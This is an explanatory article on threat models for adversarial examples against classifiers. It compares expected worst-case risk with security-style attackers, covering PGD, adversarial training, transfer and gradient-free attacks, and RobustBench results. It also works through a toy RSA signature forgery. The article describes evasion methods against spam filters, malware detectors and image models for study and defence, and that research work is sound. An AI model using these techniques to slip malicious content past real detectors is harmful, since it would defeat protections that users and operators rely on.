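# Threat models for adversarial examples: expected worst-case risk compared with security-style attackers

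## What are adversarial examples and threat models?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to cause a machine learning model to make a mistake. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) reproduces a well-known demonstration in which an attacker adds a small, calculated pattern of noise to a picture of a panda. An image model then labels the picture a gibbon with high confidence. A spam email that gets past a filter because the sender padded it with innocent words is also an adversarial example.

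A threat model specifies the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker a defence should withstand. Any claim that a model is robust depends on a threat model, because the same model may withstand an attacker who can only slightly change a few pixels but fail against one who can submit any image.

### Classifiers and the i.i.d. assumption

Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "gibbon", or "spam" or "legitimate". Developers build one from a training set, a collection of inputs with their correct labels. They adjust the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the loss, a measure of how bad an answer is given the correct label. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and its average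 is the error rate. Training usually relies on a smoother loss, because developers need to be able to calculate which small changes to the parameters would help.

A model can do well on its training set and still do poorly on new inputs, so developers hold back a separate test set. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a small network to read handwritten digits. It made no mistakes on its training images and got 1.64% of the test images wrong. The test figure estimates the ordinary error rate, which is the share of mistakes on new inputs with no attacker present.

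That estimate relies on an assumption about the inputs, usually that they are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that the training inputs, the test inputs and the inputs the model receives in use all come from the same data distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which different inputs occur. "Independent" means that knowing one input doesn't help predict the next. Rolls of a single die satisfy both conditions. When inputs do too, the error rate on a large test set is a good forecast of the error rate in use.

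A forecast based on benchmark results can be wrong even without an attacker. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, photographed an apple in a mesh bag and gave the picture to a state-of-the-art vision model, which returned only the tag "material". Benchmark photographs tend to be tidier than the ones people take with their phones.

An attacker does much more damage because they can break both halves of the assumption on purpose. They can break the "identical" half by sending unusual inputs, such as a stop sign with stickers that make a vision model misread it. Sending related inputs breaks the "independent" half. Goodfellow points out that a real attacker can search for one input that causes a mistake and then send it every time.

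A developer also cannot treat this as ordinary drift in the data. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) notes that methods for tracking change over time do not allow the change to depend on the classifier. Spammers change their emails in response to what the filter blocks, and change them again when the filter improves.

Random testing is also a poor way to find the inputs an attacker would find. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of digits until a person could hardly read them, and about half still received the right label. Changes about a sixteenth as large, calculated to fool a particular network, reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

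### How the term changed

Attacks of this kind are older than the term "adversarial examples". Biggio and Roli (2017) complain in *Wild Patterns* that many papers date the field from the 2014 work on image networks, although researchers had been attacking spam filters since at least 2004. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology guide of the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) go back further, to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988.

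Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 study of naive Bayes spam filters already has most of the elements of a threat model. Such a filter in effect gives each feature of a message, such as a word, a score for how much more typical it is of spam than of legitimate mail. It adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. The researchers observed that a spammer will not alter an email so far that it no longer helps sell the product. This limits the attacker, but the limit does not depend on whether a reader would notice the changes.

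Two groups then developed much the same method for a wider range of models. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013, posted online in 2017), attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. They assumed a detector that computes a smooth score, high for malicious files and low for harmless ones. Their procedure starts from a malicious file and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, while staying within a maximum distance of the original. They found the detectors easy to evade. Szegedy and colleagues, whose paper appeared later in 2013, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a label of their choosing. For every network and every sample they studied, they found a change that was hard for a person to see. One of their figures shows altered pictures of different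 subjects, all of which a network labels "ostrich".

The term "adversarial examples" comes from that second paper, where it meant images with imperceptible changes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a similar definition: inputs made by applying "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" to examples from a dataset. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) still required a very slight modification, but described it as one intended to cause a misclassification. The 2017 OpenAI post, by Goodfellow and five co-authors, dropped the requirement of a slight modification and defined adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake.

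Goodfellow, who recalls coining the term while helping to write the Szegedy paper, has defended this broader definition. He counts the apple in the mesh bag because he deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model, even though he altered no existing image. A mistake is a departure from the correct answer, and human perception is only a proxy for that answer because people fall for optical illusions too. An adversarial example also does not have to fool the model. If only successful attacks counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100% and therefore uninformative.

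By his own account, the field has no agreed definition, and the narrow definition is still in use. The glossary that Vassilev and colleagues compiled for NIST defines an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample" that induces an error, so the sample must be modified and the attack must succeed. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines the term as a natural input with a small change, much as the 2013 paper did.

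A practical reason to study small changes is that they make a model easier to score. If the change is small enough, the original label still applies and a program can do the scoring. With arbitrary pictures, a person has to label each one, which is slow and expensive. Goodfellow regards the small-change setting as useful for basic research but a poor description of most real attacks. The broader definition fits security questions better, because an attacker who can fool the model with an unaltered photograph has no reason to alter it.

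### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

Defining adversarial examples by the attacker's intent requires a description of the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats this description, the threat model, as part of the defence because it makes a claim of robustness falsifiable. Other researchers can try to break a claim that a model withstands a specified attacker. If a developer claims only that a model is "robust", either no experiment could refute the claim or a trivial one would, such as replacing the panda with a real gibbon.

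A threat model starts with the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any mistake, such as failing to recognise a dog in a photograph, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model makes a particular mistake, such as labelling the dog an airplane. Someone trying to get into a secure building by fooling a face recognition system needs a targeted attack, because the system has to mistake them for a person who is allowed in. In malware detection, only one direction of error may matter, because an attacker gains from passing off a malicious program as harmless but usually has no use for getting a harmless program flagged as malicious.

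"Targeted" has a second meaning in the older literature. Biggio and Roli use it for an attack on a specific set of samples, such as those of one user, and call an attack that aims at a chosen wrong label "error-specific". The meaning used in the dog example is more common today.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters, as when someone has downloaded the model and can compute which change to a pixel raises the loss fastest. A black-box attacker has at most the model's outputs, such as the labels an online service returns when a customer uploads pictures. Researchers often call the many cases in between gray-box. In these, the attacker may know the kind of model but not its parameters. Goodfellow warns that papers use "black box" inconsistently, so an author should specify the attacker's access. Biggio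 and Roli point out that even an attacker with no inside information knows something. For example, anyone attacking a classifier of animals can guess that its developers trained it on pictures of animals.

Early researchers on spam filtering already disagreed about how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. Dalvi and colleagues assumed each side knew everything relevant about the other, though they conceded this was unlikely in practice. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), called the assumption unrealistic and studied attackers who have to reverse-engineer the filter.

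An attacker without access to a filter can still benefit greatly from general knowledge, such as what legitimate email looks like. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) reports that adding random words to a short spam message, with no feedback from the filter, got only 0.04% of the altered messages delivered. Lowd and Meek also used no feedback, but they added words typical of legitimate email and could get half of the blocked spam past either of two kinds of filter. The experiments differed in more than the choice of words, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap between them is very large.

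Attackers without access to an image model can train a substitute, make adversarial examples against it, and send those to the target. Researchers call this transfer. It was unreliable among the small digit-reading networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested. Examples made for one network fooled a similar one 20.3% of the time, while examples made for the second fooled the first only 6.6% of the time. Later attackers did far better by making examples that fooled several substitutes at once. In results by Liu and colleagues that Goodfellow reproduces, images made to fool four large networks reduced the accuracy of a fifth, which was not used to make them, to between 0% and 6%.

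Partly for this reason, Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers follow the same rule, Kerckhoffs' principle, under which the method is public and only a small, replaceable key stays secret. A defence may likewise use secret random numbers, with new ones drawn for each input. A model that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand a black-box attacker with the same goals and capabilities, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

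The last part of a threat model is what the attacker can do. Adversarial examples are used after training, when the attacker can supply inputs but cannot change the training data. (Changing the training data is a different attack, called poisoning.) Most defences are designed for an attacker who takes an ordinary input, called the starting point, and may apply any change from a perturbation set. For images, this set often contains every change that alters no pixel by more than a small amount, epsilon. For PDF malware, Biggio and colleagues let the attacker add content to a file but not remove any, because removing content was not feasible.

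A perturbation set does not specify who picks the starting point, how many inputs the attacker may submit, or the consequences of a failed attempt. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, gives the example of an intruder who wears specially patterned glasses to fool face recognition at a guarded entrance. Each failed experiment at the door risks arrest, but if the same system is on sale, the intruder can buy a copy and practise at home.

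### The averaged score and the security-style attacker

Researchers usually measure robustness by the expected worst-case risk, also known as adversarial risk. They draw starting points from the data distribution, in practice by taking the test set, let the attacker make the worst permitted change to each one, and average the losses. If a mistake counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, one minus this risk is the robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. The attacker can make the worst permitted change to every input and often has full knowledge of the model, but the starting points are drawn at random and each one counts once. Goodfellow therefore describes the measure as "not truly worst case".

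Security analysts assume an attacker with a goal, who chooses a starting input that suits it, tries another if that fails, and reuses any input that works. This attacker may need to succeed only once. Suppose a classifier has a robust accuracy of 95%, meaning that it still classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly after the attack. An attacker given one of those 100 images at random will probably fail, but an attacker who can choose the image will find one of the other five and use it every time.

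## What does expected worst-case risk measure?

Expected worst-case risk is the average loss when an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each of many randomly drawn inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it in the form that most researchers now use:

$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

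In the formula, an input $x$, such as an image, has the correct label $y$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from the perturbation set $S$, and the model receives $x+\delta$. The loss $L$ depends on the model's parameters $\theta$, the altered input and the label. "Max" means that the attacker picks the permitted change with the largest loss. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this largest loss over pairs of inputs and labels drawn from the data distribution $D$. If $S$ contains only $\delta = 0$, the formula gives the ordinary average loss.

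Goodfellow calls measures of this kind "expectimax" because they take an expectation over the starting points and a maximum over the changes. He also generalizes the change to any transformation that preserves the meaning of the input, so the same formula can cover rotating an image, for example, as well as adding noise to it.

### Errors within a distance of epsilon

Researchers usually limit the size of the change, as measured by a norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, like ordinary distance. The inputs that can be reached by a change of size epsilon or less form a "norm ball" around the original input.

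If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the maximum loss is 1 whenever the ball contains at least one error. The expected worst-case risk is then the probability that the model misclassifies a randomly drawn input or some other input within epsilon of it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives essentially this interpretation. This interpretation assumes that the correct label is the same throughout the ball.

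This probability can be much larger than the ordinary error rate. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, by Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, studies inputs that are strings of $n$ random bits and measures the size of a change by the number of bits flipped. It proves that an attacker can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50% by flipping about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits per input, whatever the task. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is about 117 bits, or just over 1% of the string. Twice as many flips raise the error rate to 99%. This is possible because, when inputs have many dimensions, a region containing 1% of them is close to almost all the others. The proof does not cover photographs, because their pixels are not distributed like random bits.

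Norm balls make scoring easy because points close to a labelled image can be given the same label. Goodfellow sees this as their purpose, so in his view epsilon should be as large as possible without changing the correct answer, even if a person would notice the change to the image.

He chose the $L_\infty$ norm for the same reason. In a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, he found a 4 and a 9 with an $L_2$ distance of only 2.83. Random noise that left a digit recognisable had an $L_2$ size of 4.8, so an $L_2$ ball large enough to include the noise could also include a different digit. In the $L_\infty$ norm, the noise has a size of 0.3, which is less than the distance of 0.76 between the closest pair of different digits. (He left out 1s, many of which look like 7s.) Because this norm limits every pixel separately, the attacker cannot concentrate the whole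 change in a few pixels and erase a stroke.

Norm balls still leave out many harmless changes. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is usually a large change in any of these norms. For malware, Goodfellow suggests a different perturbation set, consisting of code changes that preserve what the program does.

### A worked example

Suppose the model misclassifies 5 of 100 test images before any change. For 30 others, the attacker can cause an error with a permitted change, but has to choose that change separately for each image. The model classifies the remaining 65 correctly under every permitted change.

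Now suppose the attacker must apply the same change to all 100 images, and the best one they can find causes 17 errors. Researchers call this a universal perturbation. A transparent sticker on a camera lens would work roughly this way, because the attacker cannot adjust it to each scene.

| Quantity | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error rate | $\mathbb{E}[L(\theta,x,y)]$ | 5% |
| Best shared change | $\max_{\delta}\mathbb{E}[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)]$ | 17% |
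| Expected worst-case risk | $\mathbb{E}[\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)]$ | 35% |
| Full worst case | $\max L$ over every input the attacker could submit | 100% |

The numbers are invented, but the order holds for any model as long as the attacker can choose to change nothing. The best shared change is then at least as damaging as no change. Choosing a change for each image is at least as damaging as sharing one, because the attacker could choose the shared change every time. In the example, the 17 images that fail under the shared change are among the 35 that fail under some change. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the full worst case is at least as high as the expected worst-case risk.

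The formulas for the shared change and the expected worst case differ only in the order of the average and the maximum. The gap between 17% and 35% is what the attacker gains by seeing each image before choosing the change.

With a loss of 0 or 1, the full worst case is 100% if the model errs on even one input that the attacker could submit, and 0% otherwise. Here any one of the five misclassified images is enough to make it 100%. Better training that cut the expected worst-case risk from 35% to 10% would still leave the full worst case at 100%, which matters if the attacker can choose the starting point.

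*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue et al., 2018) describes expected worst-case risk as a stand-in for the full worst case. Searching every possible input is infeasible, and the tester would need to know the correct label for each. Searching close to a labelled image is much easier, but the paper states that this gives only a lower bound on the full worst case.

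### Which answers count as errors?

In the standard formula, $y$ is the label of the original input, even though the model receives the altered one. Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature:

- **Corrupted instance:** the model's answer for the altered input differs from the correct label of the original. This is the standard formula.
- **Prediction change:** the model's answer for the altered input differs from its own answer for the original.
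- **Error region:** the model's answer for the altered input differs from the correct label of the altered input.

The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree if no permitted change alters the correct label. If the model also classifies every original input correctly, the prediction-change definition agrees with them too.

The three definitions can disagree even when the classifier is perfect. Suppose the inputs are three-bit strings, the correct answer is "yes" only for 111, and the model has learned exactly this rule. If an attacker changes 111 to 110, the model correctly switches from "yes" to "no". This counts as a successful attack under the other two definitions, but not under the error-region definition, because the new answer is right. An attacker needs an average of 1.625 flips to succeed under prediction change, but cannot succeed with any number of flips under the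 error-region definition.

The standard definition can also make a model look safer than it is. Diochnos and colleagues trained a simple learning algorithm on strings of 100 random bits, where the correct answer was "yes" only if certain bits were all 1. When the true rule involved 20 or more bits, the training data contained almost no "yes" examples, so the algorithm kept its initial rule that all 100 bits had to be 1. An attacker must flip about 50 bits to make this model answer "yes", so it looks very robust under the corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions. But if the true rule involves 20 bits, flipping about 10 makes the correct answer "yes" while the model still answers "no".

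For this reason, Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition. Its practical drawback is that the tester needs the correct label of every altered input, a requirement that norm balls were meant to avoid.

The problem also arises with images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best model on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small pictures in ten classes such as "horse" and "truck". They used the usual limit of 8/255, so the attack could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They showed people the altered images that had fooled the model. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, so a person, or a model that saw the images exactly as people do, would score about 90%.

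That estimate may not carry over to other models. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked an unusually robust network, and they cite earlier work in which images made to fool robust networks were more likely to fool people too.

### An attacker who shifts the distribution

The same risk can also be described with an attacker who replaces the whole data distribution with a similar one, rather than altering inputs one at a time. The tester then measures the ordinary error rate on the new distribution. In the worked example, the attacker swaps each of the 30 vulnerable images for its misclassified version and leaves the other 70 unchanged. The ordinary error rate on the new collection is 35%.

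In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog worked out when the two descriptions are equivalent. "Similar" here means close in infinity-Wasserstein distance. If the data distribution is a pile of sand that the attacker reshapes by moving grains, this distance is the furthest that any grain has to travel under the best plan, ignoring a negligible quantity of sand. Limiting it to epsilon has the same effect as limiting the change to each input to epsilon. Limiting one of the more common Wasserstein distances restricts only a kind of average, so an attacker could leave most inputs alone and move a few of them a long way.

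Their proof covers classifiers with two labels and a loss of 0 or 1. The attacker moves the inputs of each class but cannot change their labels or make one class more common. The proof also requires the set of inputs that the model gives each label to be "measurable", or regular enough to have a well-defined probability. Even then, the set of points within epsilon of such a region may not be measurable in the usual sense, which some earlier papers overlooked. Pydi and Jog fix this by using a slightly broader notion of measurability. Ordinary neural networks meet the condition because their scores vary continuously with the input.

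Minimising the expected worst-case risk is therefore a case of distributionally robust optimisation, in which a developer looks for the model with the lowest average loss under the worst distribution in some set. A low risk guarantees a low average loss under every shift that moves no input further than epsilon. The guarantee does not cover shifts that introduce new kinds of picture, such as apples in mesh bags, or that make a rare class common.

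The same mathematics gives a lower bound on the risk of any classifier. Suppose a picture of a panda and a picture of a gibbon are no more than two epsilon apart. The attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, and whichever label the model gives there will be wrong for one of them. If the two classes are equally common and at most 10% of the pandas can be paired with gibbons in this way, the lowest possible risk is 5%. Earlier researchers proved the result for equally common classes, and Pydi and Jog extended it to unequal ones. The lower bound is zero only if the classes are at least two epsilon apart, so even a perfect classifier can have a positive risk under the standard definition.

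### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues used the formula to train models as well as to test them. The developer looks for the parameters that minimize $\rho(\theta)$, which involves two nested problems. The inner problem is the attacker's: finding the worst change to each input. The outer problem is adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered inputs. In practice, the developer uses a procedure called adversarial training, which attacks each batch of training images using the model's current parameters, then updates the parameters on the attacked images with their original labels.

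The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the norm ball and takes several steps. At each step, it computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves every pixel a small, fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel is then more than epsilon from its original value, the attack moves it back to that limit. An older method takes a single step of size epsilon, which requires less computation.

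According to Bartoldson and colleagues, researchers commonly use ten attack steps on CIFAR-10, which makes each round of training take nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

PGD may not find the worst change, because the loss can have many separate peaks within the ball. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting positions around each of several images. The runs ended at different peaks, but these had very similar heights, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their experiments could not rule out isolated higher peaks that such attacks would miss.

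Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. Against white-box attacks, their best models correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 model reached 64% against weaker black-box attacks.

Adversarial training minimises an average, so it can leave a few difficult images vulnerable if that improves robustness on many others. This trade-off is sensible when starting images are drawn at random, but not when an attacker can search for the vulnerable ones.

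### Why a weak attack understates the risk

Computing the exact maximum inside a norm ball is NP-hard in general for neural networks, so no efficient method is known. Testers therefore run an attack and record the errors it finds. Uesato and colleagues point out that this can only underestimate the risk, because the attack may miss the worst change. Adding more test images does not help, because the attack will miss errors on those as well.

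In the worked example, a weak attack might find a damaging change for only 10 of the 30 vulnerable images. The tester would then report a risk of 15% and a robust accuracy of 85%, when the true figures are 35% and 65%.

Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A defence can increase it without removing any errors, for example by making gradients uninformative, known as gradient masking. To get around this, Uesato and colleagues used an attack that needs no gradients. It shifts the image slightly in a random direction and its opposite, compares the model's scores, and uses many such comparisons to estimate which way to move. The attack cut the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence from 75% to below 10%, and that of a defence for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, from 75% to 0%.

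An attack gives an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and a mathematical proof can add a lower bound. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists a small CIFAR-10 network with 32.64% accuracy under attack. The network's developers proved that it withstands every permitted change on at least 32.24% of the test images, so its true robust accuracy is between these two figures. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

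### How widely researchers use it, and the current record

By 2018, this way of testing had become standard. Gilmer and colleagues surveyed papers on defences against small changes and found that well over fifty shared a set of rules. In nearly every paper, the attacker received a starting point drawn from the data distribution and could apply any change whose norm stayed within a given limit. The average error under attack was the standard measure of success and sometimes the only one.

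Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that papers on robust models still typically report two accuracies, one on unaltered images and one under a standard attack. For CIFAR-10, that attack is usually AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes versions of PGD and a black-box method. An image counts as correct only if the model withstands all four attacks.

The model that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 has the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, at 73.71% with changes of up to 8/255, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. The model's expected worst-case risk is therefore at least 26.29%, which means it misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images either unaltered or after a change of at most 8/255. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. An undefended network on the same leaderboard has an ordinary accuracy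 of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero, while the entry from Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The mean robust accuracy across the 98 robust models in Bunzel's comparison is 53.44%.

Two higher figures have been reported, but neither is a clear improvement. Bunzel lists MeanSparse, a model that adds an extra operation to the Bartoldson network, as the most robust at 75.28%, its AutoAttack score. According to RobustBench, an attack adapted to the extra operation reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network.

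Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report the other figure, 76.63%, in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Their model is a stochastic classifier trained without adversarial examples, and its answer to the same image can vary between runs. They used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 runs, and they caution that their result is not directly comparable with the standard leaderboard scores.

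Smaller models trained with modest compute do considerably worse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% for a small network trained with a fast method, under the same limit of 8/255.

Larger models and more data are unlikely to close the gap soon. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs to predict how robust accuracy would grow with more computation. They used these results to plan the training of their best model on 300 million synthetic images. The curves level off near 90%, which is about the accuracy they estimate people would reach on the attacked images. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips.

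## How does a security threat model judge a defence?

Security researchers judge a defence by its worst result against any attacker the threat model permits, so the defence fails if even one such attacker succeeds too often. Cryptographers, who design codes and digital signatures, state the limits on the attacker most exactly, by writing the threat model as a game with rules and a winner.

### Kerckhoffs' principle

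The principle that only the key needs to stay secret comes from the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who applied it to ciphers in 1883. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened it to "the enemy knows the system". Methods are hard to keep secret because employees change jobs and anyone who buys a device can take it apart. Replacing a leaked method also means updating every device that uses it, while a user can change a leaked key in seconds.

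Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning even when the attacker has only black-box access. They say that the defender must be able to replace a secret easily after a leak, and that an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. New random numbers for each input meet both conditions, but a single random vector that the developer adds to every output does not, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can subtract it to recover the vector.

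A model's parameters are a poor secret by this test. Replacing them requires retraining the model, and Vassilev and colleagues' list of known attacks includes "model extraction", in which an attacker learns about a model by querying it.

### Why the defender moves first

A security analyst assumes that the defender commits to a defence and the attacker then studies it, which is how most products work. For example, a company has to release a malware detector before anyone can attack it, and an attacker with a copy can test programs against it until one gets through.

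The order can decide the outcome. Suppose a defender can run only one of two detectors and an attacker can use only one of two attacks. Detector A catches only attack 1, and detector B catches only attack 2. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender picks the matching detector and always wins. If the defender commits first, the attacker picks the other attack and always wins. In general, if $L(d,a)$ is the loss when defence $d$ meets attack $a$, then

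$$\max_a \min_d L(d,a) \;\le\; \min_d \max_a L(d,a)$$

The attacker commits first on the left side, and the defender commits first on the right. In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. A defender who chose the detector for each input by a secret coin toss would catch half the attacks, so secret randomness can help even against an attacker who knows the method.

Gilmer and colleagues explain that if an attacker's procedure does not depend on the defender's model, it produces inputs with a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train a new model to handle them. Several research groups built detectors that picked out adversarial examples by their statistical differences from ordinary inputs. This approach works only if the attacker goes first, and Carlini and Wagner then broke many of the detectors. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that clearer rules about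 who moves first might have prevented this cycle.

Carlini and colleagues therefore tell defenders to test against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because other researchers tuned those attacks against older defences. Carlini and Wagner once tested defences against an attacker who was unaware of them, but only to show that some failed even then. They later regretted not stating this purpose explicitly and asked others not to cite the work to support such a weak threat model.

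The standard definition of robustness differs from a security game, but the defender moves first in both. Under the standard definition, the attacker looks for the worst change to each input after training has finished.

### The signature forgery game

A digital signature lets a phone check that a software update came from its manufacturer. The manufacturer uses a secret signing key to compute a signature for each update. Anyone can have the matching verification key. A public program takes the update, the signature and the verification key, and either accepts or rejects.

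Cryptographers usually define the security of such a scheme with a game that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest introduced in the 1980s:

1. The defender generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the verification key.
2. The attacker sends messages of their choice and receives a valid signature on each one. They can look at each signature before choosing the next message.
3. The attacker submits one message with a signature. They win if the program accepts the signature and the defender never signed that message.

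These rules give the attacker more power than most would have in practice, since few signers will sign anything a stranger sends. Some come close, such as a service that certifies the date of any document. A signature on gibberish also counts as a forgery, because the designers of a signature scheme cannot know which messages some future program will act on.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows why it matters that the attacker chooses the messages. Messages are numbers, and a signature is valid if dividing its cube by 33 leaves the message as the remainder. Suppose the signer would refuse to sign 6. The attacker instead asks for signatures on 2 and 3 and gets 29 and 9. Multiplying these gives 261, which leaves a remainder of 30 when divided by 33. The cube of 30 is 27,000, which leaves a remainder of 6, so 30 is a valid signature on 6.

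Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, but the same trick would work on them without the attacker finding the signing key. Real systems prevent it by scrambling each message before signing it, which destroys the pattern. A test that gave the attacker one random message at a time and scored each one separately would miss this weakness, because the attack combines two answers.

The game has to limit the attacker's computing power, because an attacker with unlimited power could try every possible signature until the program accepted one. A valid signature exists for every message, so the designers can promise only that finding one without the signing key would take too long.

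### Negligible probability and concrete security

An attacker could also guess a signature and get lucky, so no scheme can reduce the chance of forgery to exactly zero. Cryptographers instead require the chance to be negligible. Let $f(n)$ be the attacker's chance of winning when the key is $n$ bits long. It is negligible if, for every positive number $c$,

$$f(n) < \frac{1}{n^c} \quad \text{for all sufficiently large } n$$

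A chance of success is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key length $n$. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible, but $1/n^{10}$ is not, even though it is only about 1 in $10^{21}$ for a 128-bit key.

This rule makes sense for an attacker who can try repeatedly. The usual limit on computing power is "polynomial time", meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. Such an attacker could make $n^{10}$ independent attempts. If each had a $1/n^{10}$ chance of success, at least one would probably succeed. If each had a $2^{-n}$ chance, the chance that any of them succeeded against a 128-bit key ($n = 128$) would be at most $2^{-58}$, or about 1 in 300 million billion.

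The definition describes what happens as keys get longer, so it does not determine whether a particular key is long enough. Cryptographers use concrete security for that, which puts numbers on the attacker's resources and chance of success. Suppose the designers of a scheme show that an attacker who performs $t$ steps forges a signature with probability at most $t/2^{128}$. An attacker with a million machines, each performing a billion steps per second, would need about 38 years to perform $2^{80}$ steps. Their chance of a forgery would be at most $2^{-48}$, or about 1 in 280 trillion. Even if a billion such attackers each targeted a different key, the chance that any of them succeeded would be at most about 1 in 280,000.

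This probability comes from the random choice of keys and any random numbers the signer or attacker uses, not from a distribution of messages. The guarantee therefore covers any message an attacker wants to forge, whereas expected worst-case risk depends on how often vulnerable inputs occur in the data distribution.

To support a claim like this, designers usually prove that anyone who could forge signatures could also solve a well-studied mathematical problem, such as factoring a large enough number. The belief that the problem takes too long to solve is called a hardness assumption. It could be false, but it is precise enough for other researchers to try to disprove.

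### Making a claim about a classifier testable

Carlini and colleagues want the same precision from machine learning defences, so that other researchers can refute false claims. They also hold attackers to the stated rules. To refute a claim that a defence withstands changes with an $L_2$ norm of up to 1.5, a researcher has to break it within that limit. Breaking it with a small $L_\infty$ change outside the limit is still useful, because it may show that the defence has little practical value, but it does not refute the claim.

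Testing cannot confirm such a claim the way it confirms an ordinary error rate, because robustness is a "negative goal", meaning the defender has to show that no permitted attack works. Random tests are especially weak evidence. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attacker who searches for failures may find one much sooner.

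They add that the right test depends on why someone wants robustness. A developer may want to stop a real attacker, to estimate how badly a system could behave in an unpredictable environment, or to compare machines with people. An evaluation of a spam filter whose attackers cannot see the model will differ greatly from a worst-case evaluation of a self-driving car's vision system.

Gilmer and colleagues add two requirements for a threat model meant for security. The attacker's goals should come from real systems, and neither the attacker nor the defender should have a practical strategy that always wins.

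### Taxonomies of attacks

A taxonomy gives researchers common terms for writing threat models. An influential early one comes from Marco Barreno and colleagues, who asked three questions about an attack in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006):

- **Does it affect training?** A "causative" attack changes what the model learns, while an "exploratory" attack probes or exploits a model after training.
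- **How specific is it?** A "targeted" attack aims at particular inputs, while an "indiscriminate" attack can exploit any error of a general kind.
- **What does it damage?** An "integrity" attack gets something harmful past the system, while an "availability" attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.

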